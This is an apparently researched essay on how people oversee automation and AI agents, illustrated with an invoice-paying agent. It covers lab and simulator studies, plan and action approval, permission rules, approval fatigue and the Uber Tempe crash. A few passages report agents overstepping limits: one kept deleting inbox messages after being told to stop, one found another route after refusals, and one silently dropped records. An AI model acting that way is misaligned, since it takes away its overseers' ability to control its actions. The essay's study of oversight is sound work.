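The average of −1.00 and −0.82 is −0.91, so the reported −0.90 appears to come from these two experiments alone. (The six routine figures average +0.74, slightly more than the reported +0.68.) Both experiments come from one research group in Berlin, whose members Onnasch and Manzey also worked on the meta-analysis. Two related experiments with students can't establish a general boundary, though their shared origin is no reason to doubt either result. They also contribute much of the wider finding about breakdowns. Leaving them out changes the average effect from −0.34 to −0.17, based on the other seven experiments that measured it.

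Manzey and colleagues, whose −0.82 appears in the worked example of three aids, found the same pattern. When they compared three aids for supervising a simulated technical process, people had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated one.

The aid in these experiments also failed in a way that is unusual for an AI agent. It stopped working altogether, and people had to do its job by hand. If the accounts clerk's invoice agent went offline, the clerk would know, and the difficulty would be remembering how to read a contract and which payments were in progress. AI agents more often fail by making a plausible but wrong recommendation, such as paying the old price. The clerk then has no sign that anything has failed, and has to notice the error before skill at manual work can help.

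Automating a given stage may affect people's ability to catch wrong advice differently from their ability to recover after a breakdown. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues did not measure the first ability separately, but counted cases in which people followed wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, together with questionnaires and memory tests. Only three of the six boundary experiments have a figure for situation awareness, and those figures average −0.24. Manzey and colleagues found complacency and automation bias with all their aids, whatever the degree of automation. That is evidence against a sharp boundary for following wrong advice, the error that matters most here, though it comes from a single experiment.

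The −0.90 therefore does not include the direct evidence on wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder made their aid give wrong advice and measured what happened, but the meta-analysis includes their study only as a +1 for routine performance.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

The sharpest criticism of the lumberjack effect came in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), by Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In one of the four, the participants were military personnel whose work had nothing to do with the task. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the findings may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but thought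 Onnasch and colleagues should have warned designers against applying them to complex work.

When Jamieson and Skraaning set out the results of just the four experiments, most of the correlations were zero. Routine performance improved with automation in Sarter and Schroeder's study, got worse in a study of drone routing, and did not change in the other two. The three experiments that measured situation awareness found that automation had no effect on it.

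This table is also thin evidence. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after a breakdown. A zero means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and two of the studies were tiny, with six participants in the drone-routing study and three per condition in Cummings and Mitchell's. The four experiments give good reason to doubt that the effect carries over to professionals, but they are far from showing that it doesn't.

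Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of three licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a plant's controls and behaviour. They carried out procedures under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a computerised procedure system.

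They later described the task more fully. A crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step weren't met. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. A leak, pump failure or other disturbance followed, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the stuck valve a problem again, so a crew that had not dealt with it risked losing coolant.

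The lumberjack account predicts that crews with more automation will cope worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant difference in how fast or how well crews responded, or in their workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the prediction.

They had presented this work with three other simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018. In one of the three, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The participants, mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and did not have to use the aid. In another, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in only when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases in the records where operators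 had lost track of events, but concluded after expert review that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. However, the experiment varied factors such as staffing and displays rather than the degree of automation, so it cannot show what effect less automation would have had.

### Five objections and the replies

Wickens and colleagues agreed that the field needed experiments with professionals, but did not think this one was a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and returned to the argument in 2024.

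The main objection is that the stuck valve was part of the plant, while the procedure system that helped the crew kept working as designed. Wickens and colleagues argued that a working aid may well help people manage a fault elsewhere, and that a fair test would have the aid disappear or suggest a wrong step. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that operators experience any loss of support as a failure of the automation, whatever component caused it. The 737 MAX accidents support this view, since the software did what its designers had specified but a sensor supplied the wrong angle. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness who otherwise sided with Wickens, accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures.

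Even so, the objection matters for AI agents. A procedure system that cannot continue is like an invoice agent that halts because a file is missing. Because the crew had a visible sign of trouble and no misleading advice to resist, the nuclear study provides little evidence about wrong recommendations. The −0.90 figure is limited for much the same reason.

The two sides also disagreed about how to measure situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators after each scenario to rate how important eight process parameters had been, then compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that knowing a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that the operators may have worked out what was going on only at the end. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that process control has no fully validated measure, and that the meta-analysis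 had itself accepted very indirect ones. The charge of a double standard is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure any better. The claim that automation improved situation awareness is probably the weakest part of their study.

The operators' ratings supported the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation rose, they reported statistically significant increases in the difficulty of working with the automation and of staying in the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought the study gave these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning said that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation might explain them, and that experiments would be unnecessary if researchers could trust opinions. The ratings are a reason to keep looking for a drawback, especially as they come from experts, but the crews who gave them performed no worse.

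Another objection was that the study had low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. In response, *The Harder They Fall* reports a second analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. Power rose to 0.94, and there was still no sign of an effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely meets the objection for large effects. But power depends on the assumed effect size, so the analysis could still have missed a modest decline.

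Finally, the study did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a claimed trade-off between routine work and failures, and Wickens and colleagues are right that measuring only one side cannot show a trade-off. But a study can test the prediction that more automation makes failures worse without measuring routine performance, and that prediction is the part that matters for oversight.

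### The exchange in 2024

Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have defined "automation failure" either too narrowly or too broadly, and uses three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition misses. The paper sorts failures by mechanism: an isolated part can stop working; connected systems can pass each other false information, as when a faulty sensor triggers an automatic function; or the design can leave people unable to tell what the automation is doing.

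Several of the fifteen commentaries that accompanied it agreed that experiments use too narrow a range of failures, and none defended the usual practice. Two researchers who reviewed 164 studies of automated driving found only two in which connected systems had misled each other. Shayne Loft, one of the researchers behind the air traffic experiment on reliability, noted that most experiments, including his own, schedule failures at random. Participants can therefore learn how often an aid fails but not when to expect a failure, whereas people at work learn which situations an aid handles badly. Loft also noted that people often miss the first failure and get better at catching later ones, while most experiments, including the nuclear one, present several in one session. An accounts clerk might see one bad recommendation a month, so laboratory results may overstate how vigilant people would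 be in an office.

Endsley defended the lumberjack effect with accident records. Of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, she classed 58% as cases where the crew had lost track of the situation. These records show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory and with experienced crews, but not that it grows with the degree of automation. Showing that would require knowing how often crews with less automation lost track of the situation, and how many flights automation saved.

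The argument about methods stems from a disagreement about what kind of claim the lumberjack effect is. Endsley reads it as a claim that automation raises the probability of trouble. Training, good displays or a light workload can lower that probability, so a few studies without the effect prove little. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction for designers, and say that its supporters must either demonstrate it in realistic settings or revise it. Endsley's version is more believable but less useful to a firm that wants to know what will happen in its own accounts department. Unless someone specifies how much training, displays and workload each matter, almost any result is compatible with the model.

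By then the Halden project, the Norwegian programme that ran the nuclear experiments, had begun testing how operators respond when connected systems pass misleading information to each other. Those tests should be closer to the case of an agent that reasons correctly from a bad document than anything in the original 18.

### The findings that survive

The dispute barely affects the experiments on wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots in a full-scope simulator, the kind of evidence Jamieson and Skraaning ask for. Neither side's tally has a category for the study's main result, that a wrong command hurt performance more than a wrong description. The experiments with military tasks had similar results, so it is reasonable to expect people to catch fewer errors when an agent gives them a decision rather than an assessment. The size of the difference in office work is unknown.

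The evidence for the critical boundary is much weaker. There may well be a sharp drop when automation takes over choice, but two student experiments on breakdowns are not enough to establish it, and one of them suggests that automation bias is a problem at every degree of automation. The broader lumberjack effect is well supported for students on laboratory tasks but unresolved for professionals.

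*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014) offers some further evidence that keeping a part in the choice helps people stay alert. It tested 12 professional pilots on a simulated combat task. When the computer found and identified targets but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon, pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than they did under full automation. Hancock took this as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. But a faster response to a monitoring task doesn't show that pilots would catch a wrong identification, and the Patriot crews accepted the computer's label even though they kept the decision to fire.

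Having people judge a case before they see advice gave mixed results with meals and X-rays, but it helped in a study of time pressure. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* describes two experiments in which people searched images with an aid. Time pressure made their decisions worse, and the aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. People and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. A firm that adds a reviewer to a very reliable agent can therefore lower accuracy if the reviewer overrules good advice more often than bad.

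None of these experiments shows whether the firm with one clerk should choose an agent that gives a finished assessment or one that leaves the assessment to the clerk but proposes a decision. Onnasch and colleagues noted that none of their 18 experiments compared a high level of automation at an earlier stage with a low level at a later one. Nor did any of the experiments involve an AI agent that explains itself in fluent prose and chooses its own sources.

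A firm could run the comparison itself by planting errors among real invoices, blocking the payments, and counting how many errors the clerk catches under each arrangement. If the true catch rates were 40% and 60%, the firm would need roughly 95 planted errors per arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to spread them over many months, because a clerk who finds one every morning will soon start watching for them.

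## Control over choice: approving plans and actions

The invoice agent asks the clerk for permission to pay after it has read the documents and worked out an amount, so only the decision about what to do remains open. Companies put much of their oversight at this point. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand the action to a person, who may change its details before it runs.

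A person can control an agent's choices by approving a whole plan before work starts, by approving single actions as they come up, or by writing standing rules on what the agent may do, must not do and must refer to a person. People often combine these. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes them drafting plans with their agents and setting limits before they hand over a task.

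### What each kind of approval shows

Suppose the agent has forty invoices to deal with on a Friday.

| Form of control | What the clerk approves or writes | What the clerk can see | What the clerk can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan approval | "Match each invoice to its contract, pay those that match, query the rest" | The steps, their order and any gap between them | Details the agent fills in later, such as an account number |
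| Action prompt | "Send €4,200 to this account" | One payee, one amount, one account | Steps the agent never proposed, and the combined effect of forty payments |
| Standing rule | "Ask before paying any new account" | A type of action, with no particular invoice in view | Cases that the clerk did not foresee |

The April overpayment could get past all three checks. The prompt shows the old price, which looks normal. A rule that allows any payment matching the contract lets it through if the agent has not found the March amendment. The clerk has the best chance of catching it in the plan, which lists what the agent will look up. An experienced clerk might notice that no step covers amendments. Approving a plan therefore gives the clerk some control over what information the agent gathers.

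*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a single action. If the clerk is asked to approve each payment, they can compare the account number with the supplier register. But all forty payments may be fine individually and still leave too little in the account to pay wages.

Standing rules save the most time, but they need something to enforce them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A model can ignore an instruction, but separate software can block an action whatever the model does, provided the software correctly identifies which actions a rule covers.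 Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools the rules covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Editing plans and checking steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most detailed experiment on plan approval. Its 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could check each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had about 60 people. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct.

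| Task | Rating of the agent's plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: checked steps | Correct: edited plan | Correct: did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency trades | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
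| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

He and colleagues had four hypotheses, and the results did not support any of them:

1. **Editing a plan would help people judge it.** A judgement counted as accurate if the participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. About half of the judgements were accurate in every group. For the alarm, people who could edit the plan judged it less accurately.
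2. **Editing would improve results.** It improved the plan for the currency trades but made the plans for the last four tasks worse. For the alarm, significantly fewer final results were correct.
3. **Checking steps would help people judge the outcome.** Accuracy was between 64% and 66% in every group.
4. **Checking steps would improve results.** After setting aside cases where editing had damaged the plan, the researchers found a significant gain only for the trip to Japan.

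The study's design partly explains the harm from editing. Three of the six plans already had the top rating, so participants could only leave them alone or make them worse. The television repair plan is better evidence that editing does harm, because it could have been improved but got worse. People who took part in both planning and execution also reported a higher mental load, and people were less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in.

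More worryingly, between 79% and 97% of participants who could not edit the plans trusted each of the three flawed plans, and between 81% and 97% trusted each of the three good ones. A participant's approval was therefore almost no evidence that a plan was sound. He et al. suggest that people found the flawed plans plausible because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required; one participant wrote that the plans "look nice".

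Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan was imperfect, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trust in the currency plan was not reasonable, because that plan failed every time unless somebody edited it, yet at least 80% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. The plan put two trades into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it dropped one of the trades. People who checked every action could not repair this, because they could not add a step once execution had begun. Those who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two, but few of them saw that the step needed splitting.

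In the Japan trip task, by contrast, the plan was perfect, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. People who checked each action could correct this, though more than three-quarters of them still ended up with a wrong result. Across all six tasks, the agent had a perfect plan 717 times and produced a wrong result in 235 of those cases. In almost half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail, the equivalent of sending a transfer to the wrong account.

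He and colleagues call the step checks "user-involved execution", but most of what participants did there was choice in the sense used here. The agent proposed an action, and before it ran, the participant let it proceed, gave feedback or specified a different action. Participants could also ask the agent to redo a step after seeing the result, which they did 163 times, compared with 536 corrections to proposed actions. The experiment therefore mainly compares choosing a plan with choosing single actions, and is only weak evidence about control over execution.

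GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. The finding about trust may be less outdated, since newer models write more convincing plans.

A more recent study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants, who supervised agents operating live websites on a person's behalf. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants with a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. Interventions depended on whether people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement, as well as on which controls they had. Plan approval seems to be most useful for preventing problematic actions, and it doesn't prepare people particularly well to stop those that still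 occur.

### Rules that send the decision back

With both plans and prompts, people have to judge each case while trying to get something done. Standing rules ought to solve this problem. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

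One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in the last group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

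| | Prompt for every action | Review by a model | Participants' own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who used their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who got a prompt for every action. The difference between using rules and model review was about 14 points, but not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions, so the people with prompts did not block more overreach just by refusing everything.

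Yan recruited some extra participants only for the rules group, which weakens the random assignment. Among the first 94 participants, who were all randomly assigned, the gap was slightly larger, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than prompts. However, only 16 of them wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

Rules did worse mainly because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach they saw at the prompts. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. "Never" rules blocked another 31 cases.

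The two groups' approval rates may not be directly comparable, because people with a "never" rule got no prompts for that kind of action, and those who did get prompts may have been more lenient to begin with. But this can't explain the gap in the share of overreach blocked, which covers every participant and action. If the rules group had answered its 199 overreach prompts as the first group did, about 95 cases of overreach would have gone ahead instead of 148, and the group would have blocked about 61%, much the same as the first group. The rules themselves did little harm, but people answered the prompts differently after writing the rules.

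Yan's experiment does not show why. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" took each prompt as a sign that their rules were working, or felt they had already done the careful part. Participants did not always stick to what they had said earlier. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take an action but had chosen "ask" for its category. They approved 24 of these actions when the prompt appeared.

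The categories were also too broad. Three of the four contained both required and unwanted actions, so "allow" would have permitted unwanted actions and "never" would have blocked required ones. This explains only some of the "ask" rules, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the simulation was overreach. They could not have known this in advance, so keeping the decision open was sensible.

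"Overreach" here means going beyond the assigned task, whether or not it causes harm. Even among participants who were prompted about every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call many people would welcome. Participants also had none of their own money or messages at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people write rules than of how much damage they would allow.

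It also does not show that standing rules fail in general. The participants wrote four rules in a session of about 11 minutes. A finance manager can write narrower rules, such as "never pay an account that is not in the register", and revise them after each mistake. That rule blocks the payment without a prompt, whereas "ask before paying a new account" leaves the decision to a clerk, whose judgment may vary from day to day.

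### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many requests. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, two companies that make agents, identify it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it.

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A high approval rate by itself proves little about the quality of review. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests, but so does someone who refuses 3% at random.

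Telling these apart requires planting a bad request. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

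The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. But more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before they had much reason to be tired, so cutting the number of prompts would solve only a small part of the problem. Yan's results also suggest this. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, yet approved more of the overreach they saw.

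Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and also reports that auto mode users complete more work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a real developer. Still, people in Yan's simulation had nothing at stake either, and those asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreach. The wording may account for some of the difference, because Yan described each action in plain language while the testers saw computer commands. Frequency probably matters too, since seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to an accounts clerk's day.

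For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing and just test the result.

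About 62% of the same survey respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant it full administrative control of a computer. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reports, and the behavior of Yan's participants shows how easily people can abandon such limits when they receive a plausible request.

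Many users stop approving actions one by one as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share passes 40% after 750 sessions, while user interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. So experienced users seem to move some of their control from choice to execution. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

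Users also write standing rules to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users had created a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Unlike Yan's participants, whose rules decided too little, these developers gave the agent too much freedom.

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. In a separate analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify who had made each decision in about 400,000 sessions. The model attributed about 70% of decisions on what to do to people, but only 20% of decisions on how to do it. People evidently have opinions about plans, but it is less certain that they catch bad ones. A user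 can reject a sound plan as a matter of taste, and neither analysis tested users with deliberately faulty plans.

### Does choice matter most?

The best argument for putting the human at the choice stage is that some decisions depend on values. Suppose the firm is short of cash and can pay only one of two suppliers this week. One is a small workshop that may have to lay people off, and the other is a large company that will charge interest. An agent could gather and correctly analyse every document without settling which supplier to pay, because somebody has to decide the firm's priorities.

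Irreversible actions are the other strong case for approval. The moment just before a transfer is a person's last chance to prevent it, and a refusal then stops a bad payment whichever stage the error came from. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking only after the agent has acted as "notification rather than control".

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents with a person in the loop performed better than fully autonomous ones. But these systems let people do more than approve actions, so approval can't be credited with all of the improvement.

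The argument from values is sound, but it supports oversight of plans and rules more than prompts about individual actions. The finance manager can decide once that small suppliers come first when cash is short, and the agent can apply that rule to every invoice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of failed delegation, similarly recommends building interfaces around the user's "mandate", their expectations of how the agent should carry out a task. If the clerk is instead asked "Send €4,200?" forty times, they may never consider the firm's values.

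An action's irreversibility is a good reason to let someone refuse it, but that person may still approve actions they should refuse. The testers could have refused a clearly dangerous command, but 86% of them approved it. An approval prompt based on a corrupted file is even harder to judge, because nothing about it looks dangerous.

Agents also make many choices without asking the person. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent silently drops incomplete records from a data set. It does not ask permission because it does not treat this as an action that needs approval. An agent may also continue after a refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A clerk who refuses a transfer to a new account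 may mean "not this account" or "do not pay this supplier until I have spoken to them", and a "refuse" button does not show the agent which is meant.

Control over choice therefore matters most only where the facts are clear and the open question is what to want or what to risk, or where an action cannot be undone. In the hypothetical firm with 40 bad payments, approval was the better control only when most errors began at the choice stage. Of the three forms, prompts for every action are the most familiar but have the weakest supporting evidence.

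Prompting more selectively might work better. Chen and colleagues' *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and letting low-risk steps run with a log and a later check. It also favours drafts and trial runs, which reduce the number of steps that need a prompt. For the invoice agent, this could mean one prompt a week about an €80,000 payment to a new account instead of forty every Friday.

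Anthropic's advice is similar. It makes automated review the default but still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This assumes that people examine a few important requests more closely than many routine ones. Most practitioners say they do, but none of these experiments tested whether people catch more problems when prompts are rare and clearly marked.

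## Control over execution: watching, stopping and reviewing

Control over execution covers what the clerk can do after approving Friday's forty payments. As the invoice agent sends them, the clerk can watch the transfers, interrupt the run, or take over and send the rest by hand. The clerk can also ask the bank to return money that has already left, and on Monday can compare the bank statement with the contracts.

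Each of these powers has its own requirements. The clerk can interrupt an action only if it lasts long enough for them to step in. To take over, they must know which payments have gone out and how to make the rest. Getting money back depends on the recipient, who may have spent it. Checking the statement has an effect only if it leads the clerk to recall a payment or change how the agent works the following Friday.

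Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the agent updates the ledger only at the end of a run and the clerk halts it after the twelfth transfer, the ledger will still show all forty invoices as unpaid, and somebody may pay the first twelve again.

### A perfect stop button

Suppose the clerk has a button that stops any payment instantly, never fails and has no side effects. The clerk watches while the agent handles 1,000 invoices, 40 of them wrongly. The screen shows only "payment in progress", so the clerk can't see which payee the agent has identified, which price it has applied or whether it found the March amendment.

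This clerk can stop any payment but has no way to tell which ones are bad. If they press the button at random for one payment in ten, they will on average stop 4 bad payments and 96 good ones. Pressing more often stops more of both in the same proportion, and a faster button would make no difference.

If the screen also shows the payee's name and the amount, a clerk who knows the suppliers can use the same button to stop a transfer to a stranger. The April overpayment still goes through, because the screen doesn't show that the amendment is missing.

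The overseer does not need to know what the system has concluded if, like the operator who stops a factory robot by reflex, they can see the danger directly. But some evidence has to reach them, from the system or from the world, and it has to arrive early enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to work < time from the first visible sign to the harm

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, similarly argue that the pause buttons, approval checkpoints and undo options companies build into agents let a user intervene only if the user knows enough about the agent, sees enough of its work and has enough control over it. In the products they observed, companies put more effort into these controls than into helping users understand what the agent was doing, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

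### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system. A driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, and could disengage the system immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

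| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car and driver did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Not yet detected | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | No response |
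| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Steering around it is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
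| 1 | | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The driver turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | | The driver brakes |

Information gathering worked, since the sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. The error was in analysis. The system predicted where an object would go next from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Each time it relabeled Herzberg, it lost the record of her steady walk across the road. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

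Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system could check the hazard and the driver could take over, but the driver got no alert when the pause began. If the system then calculated that it couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Over the last 1.2 seconds, braking under that limit would have slowed the car by only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. The system lost far more time to relabelling Herzberg than it did to the pause.

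The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked at the bottom of the centre console, where the phone lay, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, street lights lit the road well enough and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

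That estimate may be slightly generous. Even an attentive driver could not see how the system had labelled Herzberg, because the tablet on the dashboard showed only the route and the car's progress along it. Uber also expected drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misclassified something. A driver who saw Herzberg might therefore have waited a moment to see whether the car would brake. Still, most people would probably brake for a pedestrian in the road without wondering how the software had classified her.

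The Tempe crash therefore differs from the case of the perfect button. The driver had a working control and could have seen the danger through the windscreen, but she wasn't looking. Self-control was the most plainly unmet of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

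Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and replaced the laptop with a tablet. This let Uber run more cars, but the driver sometimes had to look away from the road. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

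Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the Volvo either avoided it or slowed down significantly.

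Each test car had a camera pointed at the driver, so Uber could have discovered phone use by watching the recordings. It rarely watched them, and usually did so after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had completed the route 73 times with the system in control.

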